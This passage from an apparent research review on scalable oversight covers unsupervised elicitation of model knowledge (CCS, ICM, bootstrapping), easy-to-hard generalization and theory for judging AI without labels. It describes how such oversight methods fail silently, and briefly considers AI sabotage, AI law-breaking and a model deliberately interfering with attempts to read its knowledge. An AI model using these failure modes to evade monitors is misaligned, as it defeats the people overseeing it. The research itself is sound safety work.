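1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the model's activations for each.
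2. From each activation, subtract the average over all statements with the same ending. Otherwise the clearest difference between the two would be the last word.
3. Train a linear probe that converts an activation into a probability *p* that the statement is true.

For a pair of statements x⁺ and x⁻, the probe minimizes

loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The formula uses no true labels. Its first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 every time, so the second term pushes one of the two probabilities toward zero. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.05, and one that gives 0.5 twice has a loss of 0.25.

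Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on true labels, which served as the ceiling, gave 83.7%. Burns, Ye and colleagues also put absurd answers to other questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model did not fall. However, a prefix of correct answers affected the models in much the same way, so the drop may come from a confusing prompt rather than from a model giving wrong answers while representing the right ones internally.

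The evaluation used labels in two places besides the final score. The researchers balanced each dataset so that both answers were equally common, which requires knowing the answers. They also used labels to set the sign of the probe. CCS sorts statements into two groups, but its loss doesn't determine which group is true, so they scored both assignments and reported the higher accuracy. On a test of 400 questions, this raises the average score of a probe that guesses at random from 50% to only about 52%. But a user who has no labels and picks the wrong sign will get 29% accuracy instead of the reported 71%.

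The paper's appendix describes a way to tell, without labels, which group contains the true statements. If two statements fall into different groups, one of them must be false, so the combined statement "both are true" is also false. The group that the combined statement falls into is therefore the false one. This works only if the model can classify combined statements correctly, and the reported scores don't rely on this method.

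### Other features that fit the loss

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can have zero loss even if its outputs don't depend on which answers are true. Its outputs can depend instead on any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of words. If h is 1 when a question has the property and 0 when it doesn't, a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h makes both terms of the loss zero. The proof doesn't show that training would ever produce such a probe, so the researchers tested this experimentally.

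One experiment used prompts that asked whether a film review was positive, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each. Many of the CCS probes detected the added word perfectly, while accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). In another version, the prompt stated what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion. They may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" matched an earlier one. The consistency requirement also seems to contribute little. PCA, a standard technique that finds the direction in which data vary most, ignores consistency, but its answers agreed with those of CCS more often than the two methods' accuracies would explain.

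Stricter consistency requirements might exclude bananas and sheds. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that they would exclude the beliefs of people whom the model can simulate, because those beliefs are consistent too. Representing what different political groups or cultures believe helps a model predict internet text. This is a serious problem for superhuman AI, because a probe that had found "what an educated person would say" would score well on every question that people can answer but go wrong on the questions they need it for.

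### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for consistency among the labels of a whole dataset. Internal coherence maximization (ICM) searches for the set of labels D with the highest score

U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labels) − I(D).

The sum measures how well the model can predict each label yᵢ from the others. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one math problem both labeled "true", and α sets the balance between the sum and I(D). Without I(D), the search could give every example the same label, which makes all of them easy to predict, and on one dataset it did so almost every time.

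The search starts with about eight random labels. It then picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, repairs any contradictions and keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, to avoid getting stuck. The sign problem is less severe here because the labels are the words "True" and "False", whose meanings the model has already learned. Wen, Ankner and colleagues also adjusted α based on how fast the search ran, without using validation data.

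The table compares models that learned from ICM's labels with models that learned from labels supplied by people or an answer key:

| Task | Supplied labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school math problem correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this claim true or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
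| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | – |

The researchers used the labels to choose CCS's best layer and the better of its two signs, but it still did much worse than ICM. On Alpaca, the supplied labels came from one annotator per example, while the test answers came from a majority vote of four. ICM therefore beat ordinary human labeling on Alpaca, but this doesn't show that it beat the best labeling people could do.

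#### Answers that people can't supply

The blog task resembles the target setting more closely than the others. Five annotators, all native speakers with extensive experience in reading and writing, identified the man's post in only 60% of test pairs, where guessing gives 50%. Their judgments could not have produced a good answer key, but the dataset includes the answers because the bloggers stated their own gender. Researchers can therefore score a model on questions that it answers much better than the available supervisors do.

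It also addresses part of Farquhar and colleagues' objection. If ICM had only drawn out what people like the annotators believe about men's and women's writing, it should have scored about 60%, not 80%. The task may still be easier than the ones that matter, because the model had presumably read a lot of text by writers of known gender during pretraining.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues also designed a task on which ICM was bound to fail. They generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and labeled that one better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem corresponds to this preference. The researchers saw the failure because they had the labels. A user with the same preference and no labels would presumably have received a coherent set of judgments about some other poetic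 quality.

In their largest experiment, they used a faster variant of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of answers, trained a reward model on these labels, and used it to train an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. Another reward model scored this assistant, on average, as highly as one trained with production-grade human labels, with better scores on chat and safety and worse scores on math and code. On a standard test of reward models, the one trained on 5,000 human labels did better on average than the one trained with ICM.

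#### How much ICM contributes

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) reported that much simpler methods come close to the same results. One is bootstrapping, in which the model labels some examples and then sees its own labels as examples in the next round. On Alpaca, when the prompt contained a single example with a random label, the model scored within a percentage point of its score with several true labels. On the blog task, the model scored about 75% when asked directly, compared with roughly 65% in the original study. With many true labels it scored about 78%, which leaves a gap of about 3 points for an unsupervised method to close, rather than 15.

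Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM, although its authors confirmed the settings. On Alpaca, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labeled all 256 examples. As in the weak-to-strong experiments, only someone with the correct labels could have known to stop at the peak, so they declined to report the early-stopped figure as the result.

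On TruthfulQA, they suspect that true labels leaked into the method. The dataset lists several answers to each question, and the consistency rule required answers with the same true label to receive the same predicted label. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government. If the model recognizes one answer as plainly wrong, the rule can extend that label to the other wrong answers, including ones the model was unsure about. A user in the target setting couldn't write this rule, because knowing which answers share a label requires the answer key.

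None of this means that the models lacked the knowledge. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain methods of this kind by what the model learned before anyone applied them. They define coherence as the joint probability that the pretrained model gives to a complete set of answers, and show that favoring coherent answers amounts to favoring those that are easy to describe in the model's terms. Their main theorem concerns learning from N true labels plus unlabeled questions. It states that the best guarantee on worst-case accuracy comes from the prior that most closely approximates the process generating the true answers, and they argue that a pretrained model is the closest one available. The penalty for incoherence in their formula is roughly

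√(−log₂ P(answers) / N),

so the guarantee disappears when N is zero. For that case they offer a conjecture. Even with labels, the closest available prior may not be close enough, and on questions beyond human ability nobody could easily tell.

### Easy-to-hard generalization

If a few labels help, people could supply them for the questions they are able to check and hope that the training extends to harder ones. This is *easy-to-hard generalization*. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measure it with the supervision gap recovered:

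SGR = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised).

The formula uses three scores on *hard* test questions, from a model trained on easy questions, the same model trained on hard ones, and the same model with no training on the task. It works like PGR, except that its baseline is the strong model's score without task training instead of a weaker supervisor's score. Like PGR, it requires true labels, in this case for the hard questions.

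On four question-answering datasets, training on easy questions usually recovered 70 to 100% of the gap. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, regardless of difficulty. Easy data can even work better than hard data, because people make more mistakes when they label hard questions. In one experiment, training on easy data gave better results once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. But training recovered less of the gap when the training questions were much easier than the test questions. On college science questions, training on eighth-grade questions recovered 74% of the gap, while training on third-grade questions recovered 57%. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only on questions for which people had reliably established the answers, which excludes unsolved scientific problems.

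Later results are less encouraging. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked questions by how well thousands of language models had answered them, split each dataset into ten difficulty levels and trained models on one level at a time. The models did best on neighboring levels, and on more distant ones they sometimes did worse than without the training. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports that a math model trained only on easy or only on hard problems did worse on the other kind, though according to Kordi and colleagues the same study found that reward models can generalize from one kind to the other.

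The disagreement is partly about what counts as hard. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures such as school grade, but Kordi and colleagues found that these barely correlate with what is hard for models. A college question that a model finds easy is a weak test of whether it can generalize to hard questions. Human difficulty still matters for oversight because it determines which answers people can check. But nobody knows how hard the questions people can't check will be for the model, and Kordi and colleagues' measure can't be applied to them because it requires an answer key.

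### Three challenges

Most of these tests used datasets in which truth was the most prominent feature, true and false examples were about equally common, and every question had an answer. In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues published *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, which removes these simplifying conditions one at a time.

The researchers tested prompts and probes on Llama 3.1 models. The prompting methods included bootstrapping, which they chose as an equivalent of ICM that needs less compute. The probes included CCS, PCA and an easy-to-hard probe trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger. Prompts and probes that used true labels served as performance ceilings.

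#### Features more prominent than truth

The first experiments paired a correct and an incorrect solution to each GSM8K problem. In one version, the prompt mentioned that a professor had given the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random. This sycophancy cue lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution changed most results by less than 5 points, and changing the tense changed them by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suppose that the professor's opinion is more prominent to the model.

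They then used datasets in which the competing feature occurs naturally. LIAR is a collection of political statements with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method's verdicts matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. On a set of news comments, when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, every method except bootstrapping produced labels that matched toxicity at least as well as they matched explicitness.

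#### Unbalanced data

A company looking for sabotage will have many harmless examples and few or no harmful ones. Canavan and colleagues imitated this with sequences of ten computer commands. Some sequences downloaded and ran malware, and the rest were safe. The training data was 50%, 99% or 100% safe sequences. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one (guessing gives 0.5).

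With 99% or 100% safe sequences, no method exceeded 0.75 except the easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't use this training data. That probe reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter one. Results were already poor with balanced data. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the paper, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute this to prominent features such as answer length.

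Imbalanced training data could plausibly hurt CCS because the method subtracts the average for each ending. If every claim in the data is correct, every statement ending in "True" is true and every one ending in "False" is false, so the subtraction should remove the difference between true and false statements along with the difference in the last word. CCS and PCA did get much worse on GSM8K when all the training solutions were correct. But when all of them were incorrect, both methods did as well as with balanced data or better, which the same reasoning can't explain.

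#### Questions without an answer

For the last challenge, Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political value judgments, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would be confident about the math and undecided about the politics. They measured this by

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X),

where G is the set of scores on math, and X is an equal mixture of the scores on math and politics. A method that treats both alike gets 50%. One that gives every political claim the same score, equal to the average for math, gets 100%.

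Some methods judged the math well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but none of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached a relative confidence of 60%. In some cases, the method had learned to tell math from politics instead of true from false. Bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct, so a user who trusted its confidence would have mistaken a political preference for a fact.

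#### Labels in the evaluation

The methods train without labels from the task, but Canavan and colleagues used labels in two ways when testing them. For the fully unsupervised probes, they chose the sign that gave the higher AUROC, so a probe that ranked 70% of pairs the wrong way round would count as 0.70 instead of 0.30. They also chose to read the layer of the model where CCS had done best on the original GSM8K problems. A user might be able to choose the layer with an older, labeled task, but choosing the sign requires labels from the new task, or something like the untested trick with combined statements. Both choices favor the methods, so they don't weaken the evidence that the methods fail, though they would have made good results less convincing.

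#### Two attempted remedies

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways to make the methods more robust. First, they combined up to 256 probes, hoping that some of them tracked truth even if the most prominent feature was something else. Second, they mixed supervision from easy questions with an unsupervised method, for example by adding the loss on number comparisons to the CCS loss. They also combined the two ideas by giving more weight to probes that did well on the easy questions.

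These methods sometimes helped, but no method worked reliably on all three challenges. On LIAR, ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods whose verdicts followed accuracy more than political leaning, but the same ensembles didn't avoid the competing feature in the news comments. Someone with a new dataset would have to guess whether it was more like LIAR or the comments.

### Silent failure

Canavan and colleagues' warning about silent failure, quoted in the opening section, refers to uses such as detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Nobody could test a method on such cases beforehand. A probe that had found political leaning could have a low loss, and bootstrapping produced confident labels for questions that have no answer. The quantities a user can observe would therefore look much the same whether or not the method had worked.

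Their experiments don't cover the further danger that a model might deliberately interfere with attempts to read its knowledge. They also didn't test methods that fine-tune the whole model, and some of their data are artificial, since few real datasets mix school math with politics. They recommend testing new methods on datasets with these difficulties, but add that real tasks may have other, unforeseen ones.

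Some failures can be detected without labels. Farquhar and colleagues propose their modified prompts as a routine check for new methods. A user who doesn't know which solution is correct can still add the professor's opinion at random, as with planted hints, and see whether the verdicts follow it. If they do, the method is unreliable on this data. Otherwise, the method may still be following a mistaken belief that the user shares and so has no reason to test for.

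## What theory can establish from disagreement, partial answers or a few labels

A user without an answer key can still count how often models agree, ask experts which answers are certainly wrong, or pay for a small number of true labels. The experiments on unsupervised elicitation suggest that observable numbers can look the same whether or not a method has worked. Theorems can establish exactly what follows from such numbers, but every theorem needs assumptions, and most of these concern the answers that nobody has.

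The table lists five results, starting with those that need no true labels.

| What the user has | What follows | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A student's disagreement with its weak supervisor | A minimum for how much the student improves on the supervisor | The truth is among the things the student could learn |
| Two judges' answers | A maximum for the accuracy of the worse judge | Every question has a correct answer |
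| Three or more judges' answers | An estimate of each judge's accuracy | The judges' mistakes are independent |
| One wrong option per question | An estimate of a model's accuracy | The named option is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones |
| Many judge verdicts and a few true labels | A more precise estimate of a model's accuracy | The true labels come from a random sample |

### Disagreement between student and supervisor

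A student that disagrees with its weak supervisor may be correcting the supervisor's mistakes or adding new ones. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions the disagreement is always a net gain. Their theorem is about predicting numbers, such as the solubility of a molecule. A model's error is the average squared difference between its predictions and the truth. The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels. The theorem states that

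student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

For example, suppose a quiz asks the same numerical question twice in different words. The student treats both wordings as the same question, so it always gives them the same answer. The supervisor doesn't notice and answers 6 and 8. Training moves the student as close to these labels as it can get, which is 7 both times, so the misfit is (1² + 1²)/2 = 1. If the true answer is 5, the supervisor's error is (1² + 3²)/2 = 5 and the student's error is 4.

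The proof is geometric. It treats each complete set of predictions as a point in space, so that errors and misfit become squared distances.

1. Training picks the point closest to the weak labels among all the points that the student could reach.
2. The truth is also one of the reachable points, by assumption. So is every point on the straight line between the student and the truth, because the theorem assumes that the reachable points form a *convex* set, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also a member. None of the points on this line can be closer to the weak labels than the student is. The line from the student to the truth and the line from the student to the weak labels must therefore meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees.
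3. In a triangle with such an angle, the square of the side opposite it is at least the sum of the squares of the other two. That side runs from the weak labels to the truth, and its square is the supervisor's error. The squares of the other two sides are the student's error and the misfit.

The misfit is the part of the weak labels that the student cannot reproduce. If the student can reproduce the truth, that part must be error.

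The convexity assumption holds if training adjusts only the last, linear layer of a network, but it generally fails if training adjusts every layer, as it did in most of Burns and colleagues' experiments. The theorem also assumes that the student fits the weak labels as closely as it can, so it doesn't cover stopping training early or adding a confidence loss. A more flexible student is more likely to be able to represent the truth, as the theorem assumes, but it is also more likely to be able to copy the weak labels exactly. If it does, the misfit is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee any gain.

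A user can't calculate the student's accuracy from the theorem, because the right-hand side contains the supervisor's unknown error. If the true answer to the quiz question were 100, the supervisor's error would be 8,650 and the student's 8,649, but the misfit and the gain would both still be 1. Since the student's error can't be negative, the supervisor's error must be at least as large as the misfit. A user without labels therefore knows a minimum for the supervisor's error, but no maximum for either model's.

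The user also cannot tell whether the student is able to give the correct answers. Perhaps the two wordings were different questions, 6 and 8 were both correct, and the student was wrong. The misfit is still 1, but the supervisor's error is now 0 and the student's is 1.

Charikar and colleagues produced this reversal in simulations. The misfit almost exactly equalled the gain when an eight-layer network learned from a two-layer one, but it almost exactly equalled the loss when they swapped the roles. The reversal also occurred without a swap when they cut the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each, because the larger network then learned a worse representation than the smaller one. They conclude that the "strong" model is the one with the better representation, which need not be the more complex one. Supervisors of a superhuman model would probably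 assume that it was the strong one, but they couldn't confirm this without labels.

A more general version of the theorem allows for a student that cannot quite represent the truth, but it adds error terms to the bound. These terms mattered on a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fat. For all eight supervisors, the student's error exceeded the supervisor's error minus the misfit, by 0.04 to 0.17 (the students' errors were between 1.07 and 1.24). Choosing the student with the smallest difference between supervisor error and misfit still gave the best of the eight. But calculating that difference requires the supervisor's error, and anyone with the labels to measure that could measure the students' errors directly.

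Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the theorem to classification, which covers most weak-to-strong experiments. They measure misfit by the KL divergence between the student's probabilities and the supervisor's, and gain by the reduction in cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. The theorem doesn't guarantee a gain in accuracy. It also requires an unusual form of training that reverses the order of student and supervisor in the loss and averages the outputs of *k* small classifiers on top of the strong model. The averaging makes the set of functions the student can learn approximately convex, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

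Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested this with k = 100 on four language datasets, with GPT-2 supervising three larger versions of itself, and on two image datasets. Students with a larger misfit had a lower loss, as expected. However, the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, so using it as a minimum for the gain would have been too optimistic. They suggest that the assumption about the truth is a major reason. Even when they trained the strong models on true labels, a considerable loss remained. When they scored everything against the predictions of the best strong model instead of the truth, gain and misfit matched more closely. This supports their explanation, but they needed true labels to train that model.

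### What two judges' answers rule out

The misfit theorem depends on what the student can learn. A weaker conclusion needs only arithmetic. If two judges answer 100 yes-or-no questions and disagree on 30, exactly one of them is right about each of those 30. Even if both are right about the other 70, they have at most 30 + 2 · 70 = 170 correct answers between them, so at least one judge has 85 or fewer. In general, if two judges disagree on D of Q questions, then

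correct answers of the worse judge ≤ Q − D/2.

This also holds for questions with more than two options, where both judges may be wrong when they disagree. If they agree on everything, the formula rules out nothing, because both could have 100 right answers or none.

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this kind of reasoning to build alarms. The user sets a minimum accuracy that every judge must reach on every type of question. A program then checks every possible composition of the answer key, such as 8 questions of one type, 9 of another and 8 of a third. The alarm goes off if no composition would allow all the judges to meet the minimum, because at least one judge must then fall short.

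The example comes from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which graders compare two chatbots' answers and decide whether A is better, B is better or they are tied. Two graders, GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's authors, gave the following verdicts on 25 pairs:

| Grader | A is better | B is better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |

Suppose the user requires both graders to judge more than two thirds of the pairs of each type correctly. GPT-4 declared only 3 ties. If the answer key contained 5, GPT-4 would have recognized at most 60% of them, so the key can contain at most 4 if GPT-4 meets the requirement. By the same reasoning, GPT-4's verdicts allow at most 5 pairs in which A is better, and the authors' verdicts allow at most 14 in which B is better. That makes at most 23 pairs, but there are 25, so at least one grader fails the requirement, whatever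 the right answers are.

Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm would go off at any requirement above 46%, but the published counts don't support a threshold that low. They are compatible with an answer key in which A is better 6 times, B is better 15 times and 4 pairs are tied. GPT-4 could then be right on 4 of the 6, all 15 and 3 of the 4, and the authors on 5 of the 6, 10 of the 15 and all 4. Both graders would be right at least two-thirds of the time on every type, so these counts justify an alarm only for requirements above two-thirds.

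The graders' actual performance is also far from the 67% limit. GPT-4 recognized only about 14% of the ties when measured against the majority of human experts.

Counting verdicts ignores which pair each verdict belongs to. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, gives the example of two judges who give the same number of each verdict but disagree on every pair. Comparing their verdicts pair by pair would raise an alarm that their totals would not.

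A major advantage of this approach is that it assumes nothing about how the judges' mistakes are related, so the conclusion holds whether they make the same mistakes or different ones. But the alarm doesn't identify the judge at fault, and it doesn't go off when all the judges agree on a wrong answer. It also can't show whether the questions have correct answers at all. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests treating a proposed answer key as one more judge. If two judges pass without the key but the alarm goes off when it is included, the key may be wrong.

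This also applies to human experts, who agreed on about 80% of comparisons in MT-Bench. If two experts disagree on 20% of the questions, at least one of them is wrong on 10% or more. Corrada-Emmanuel argues that researchers who build answer keys from the verdicts of experts who disagree should report such limits. Readers can then see the highest accuracy the experts could have, which isn't obvious from the agreement rate alone.

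### Estimating accuracy from three or more judges

To get an estimate instead of a limit, the user has to assume something about how the judges' mistakes are related. Latent-class models, in which the true answer is never observed, usually assume that the mistakes are independent given that answer. This means that among questions with the same true answer, one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Corrada-Emmanuel credits Dawid and Skene with first addressing this problem in 1979, for doctors whose cases had no known right answer.

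The idea is easiest to see with three judges who answer yes-or-no questions and are as accurate when the answer is "yes" as when it is "no". Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be their accuracies. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement of judges 1 and 2 = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

With c = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a perfect judge, this becomes

2 · agreement − 1 = c₁c₂.

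Three judges form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknowns. If judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the products c₁c₂, c₁c₃ and c₂c₃ are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then c₁² = 0.48 · 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so c₁ is 0.8 and judge 1 is right 90% of the time. Judges 2 and 3 are right 80% and 70% of the time.

Two judges have only one agreement rate between them, which is not enough to determine two unknown accuracies. Even with three judges, accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates as 90%, 80% and 70%, so the user also has to assume that the judges are mostly better than chance.

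Dawid and Skene's method is more general. It allows more than two possible answers and gives each judge a separate error rate for each kind of mistake. The calculation goes back and forth between the answers and the error rates:

1. Guess the true answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat these guesses as true and calculate how often each judge mistakes one answer for another.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible true answer, then return to step 2 until the numbers stop changing.

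The result can differ from the majority vote. Suppose a judge with 90% accuracy calls a code change safe and two judges with 60% accuracy call it unsafe. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favor of "safe" are (0.9 · 0.4 · 0.4) to (0.1 · 0.6 · 0.6), or 4 to 1.

In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that two medical tests can be enough if doctors use both on two populations with different rates of the disease. The six unknowns are the share of sick people in each population and two error rates for each test. Each population gives three independent frequencies, because the two tests have four possible combinations of results and their shares add up to 1. The resulting six frequencies are just enough to determine the six unknowns, provided each test has the same error rates in both populations. For code review, the populations could be changes from two different sources. If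 the changes from one source were harder to understand, reviewers would probably make more mistakes on them, and the calculation would be wrong.

#### When judges share their mistakes

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail for AI judges, since models tend to make the same mistakes, as a later section describes. Shared mistakes can make the formula overestimate accuracy. For example, if three judges all give the same wrong answer to the hardest 20% of yes-or-no questions, and on the rest each is right 90% of the time with independent mistakes, then each judge's true accuracy is 72%. Any two of them agree on 85.6% of all questions, so the formula estimates their accuracy at 92%.

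The judges could have given exactly the same answers and been right about the hardest 20%, in which case their accuracy would have been 92%. The two situations differ only in the answer key, so no formula that uses only the judges' answers can distinguish them. Adding more judges wouldn't help if they made the same mistakes on the same questions.

Each pair of these judges disagrees on 14.4% of the questions, so at least one judge in each pair is right on no more than 92.8%. This arithmetic limit still holds in both situations, but it cannot distinguish 72% accuracy from 92%.

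### Experts who can only rule out an answer

Since answers alone can't settle the matter, the user needs some information about the truth, but not necessarily the full answer. For example, a cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but certain that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) estimates a model's accuracy from such *complementary labels*, each of which names one wrong option.

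Let each question have K options, and let the expert's label be equally likely to name any of the K − 1 wrong ones. When the model is right, its answer never matches the label. When the model is wrong, its answer matches with probability 1/(K − 1). The match rate is therefore (1 − accuracy)/(K − 1), and

accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) · match rate.

With four options and a match rate of 10%, the model is right on 70% of the questions.

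Experts choosing freely would probably not pick evenly among the wrong options. They might rule out the most absurd one, which the model would also avoid. In the example, the model's wrong answers match the label one time in three. If experts named the model's wrong answer only one time in six, the match rate would fall to 5% and the estimated accuracy would rise to 85%.

Yin and colleagues avoid this by choosing which option an expert judges. Each option has its own specialist. For every question, the researchers pick one specialist at random and ask whether the option in that specialist's field is the answer. A "no" gives a complementary label, and a "yes" gives an ordinary true label. Because the choice is random, every wrong option has the same chance of being ruled out.

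Random selection doesn't protect against specialists who make the same mistakes as the model. Suppose specialists accept the model's wrong answers half the time when asked about them. Many of the matches then disappear, and the model's accuracy estimated from the complementary labels is 84% instead of 70%. The wrongly accepted answers are also recorded as true labels that agree with the model.

#### The number of labels needed

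A complementary label carries less information than a true one. To estimate accuracy equally well, the user needs

1 + (K − 2)/accuracy

times as many of them. With four options and an accuracy of 70%, this is about 3.9 times as many. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it is 71 times as many.

Yin and colleagues tested the formula on standard benchmarks with small GPT models. Each estimate used 300 complementary labels (120 on GPQA), and the table shows the average of three estimates:

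| Benchmark | Accuracy by the full answer key | Estimate from complementary labels | Typical error of one estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 78.0% | 77.0% | 8.0 points |
| MedQA (medicine) | 92.7% | 92.7% | 2.7 points |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 59.5% | 59.2% | 9.4 points |
| MATH, answering directly | 44.2% | 48.4% | 7.7 points |
| MATH, reasoning first | 83.9% | 80.4% | 5.0 points |

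The averages are close, but a single estimate could easily be off by several points. On 496 Japanese financial reports, where the model had to pick the company's industry from 16 options, the typical error was about 16 points when the model's accuracy was only around 20%. With 3,269 reports, the typical error fell to about 6 points. Combining the complementary labels with a smaller number of true labels made the estimates steadier on every benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, for instance, the typical error was 1.8 points, compared with 2.4 for the true labels alone.

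No specialist took part in these tests. The researchers created all the complementary labels from the answer keys, so the results confirm the mathematics but do not show how reliably real experts can rule out an option.

They also used the estimated accuracy as the score in an automatic search for better ways of combining several calls to a language model. On three benchmarks, the search found designs that beat those made by hand. They ran the search separately with the raw share of avoided options and with the corrected accuracy, and reported the better result. The two scores always rank designs in the same order, so the runs were effectively two attempts at the same search, and reporting only the better one somewhat overstates how well the method works.

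The specialists as a group know the answers, because if all of them looked at the same question, one would say "yes". The method therefore suits questions that a panel can answer but no single person can, and it saves work because each question needs only one member of the panel. It doesn't help with questions that the whole panel can't answer. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that neither kind of label is reliable once people can no longer give feedback and the truth becomes unclear. They also note that the method needs a fixed list of options. Some open tasks can be put in this form, such as finding a software bug by asking the engineers for each component whether the bug could be theirs.

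### A few true labels and many cheap ones

A team with some true labels may want to supplement them with an AI judge's answers. Trusting the judge is risky, especially when the evaluated models are better than it. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that the ranking can even reverse. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. One model gives the same answers except that it corrects the judge's mistakes on 5% of the questions, and another does so on 10%. The first model then scores 95% against the judge's answers and the better one scores 90%, because every correction counts as an error.

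The usual remedy is to measure the judge's bias on a small sample and subtract it. One version, *prediction-powered inference*, calculates

estimate = judge's approval rate on many answers + (experts' approval rate − judge's approval rate) on a few.

Suppose the judge approves 80% of 10,000 answers. Experts check another 200 and approve 70% of them, while the judge approves 76% of the same 200. The judge's approval rate is 6 points too high on this sample, so we subtract 6 points from 80% and estimate 74%. A refined version of this method gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are uninformative, so that using them never makes the estimate less precise.

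#### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues found that using a judge's verdicts can reduce the number of true labels needed by at most half, if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. They define the judge's accuracy as the share of its verdicts that agree with the truth, and assume it is at least 50%. The limit applies to every unbiased method that uses a random sample of true labels and has no prior knowledge of the judge's errors, however many verdicts the judge supplies.

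The proof starts from how informative the judge's verdict is about whether an answer is correct. Let *b* be the share of the evaluated model's answers that are correct, and let *r* be the probability that an answer is correct given the judge's verdict on it.

1. Before the verdict, the variance of "correct or not" is b(1 − b). After the verdict, the remaining variance is r(1 − r), averaged over all answers. If ρ² is the share of the variance that the verdict removes, no method can do better than multiply the value of the true labels by 1/(1 − ρ²).
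2. Imagine someone who guesses "correct" with probability *r* and "incorrect" otherwise. This person is wrong with probability 2r(1 − r). The remaining variance is therefore half of the person's error rate.
3. If the judge is no more accurate than the model, this error rate is at least 1 − b, the model's own error rate.
4. The remaining variance is then at least (1 − b)/2. Dividing by b(1 − b) shows that a share of at least 1/(2b) remains, so the multiplier is at most 2b.

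Since *b* can't exceed 1, the multiplier can't exceed 2. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the limit is 1.6, so a team that would otherwise need 1,000 true labels still needs at least 625.

Even this saving isn't guaranteed. A judge that approved every answer from this model would agree with the truth 80% of the time but would save nothing, because its verdicts carry no information. So high agreement between a judge and human experts, which researchers often cite in the judge's favor, doesn't show that the judge would save anything.

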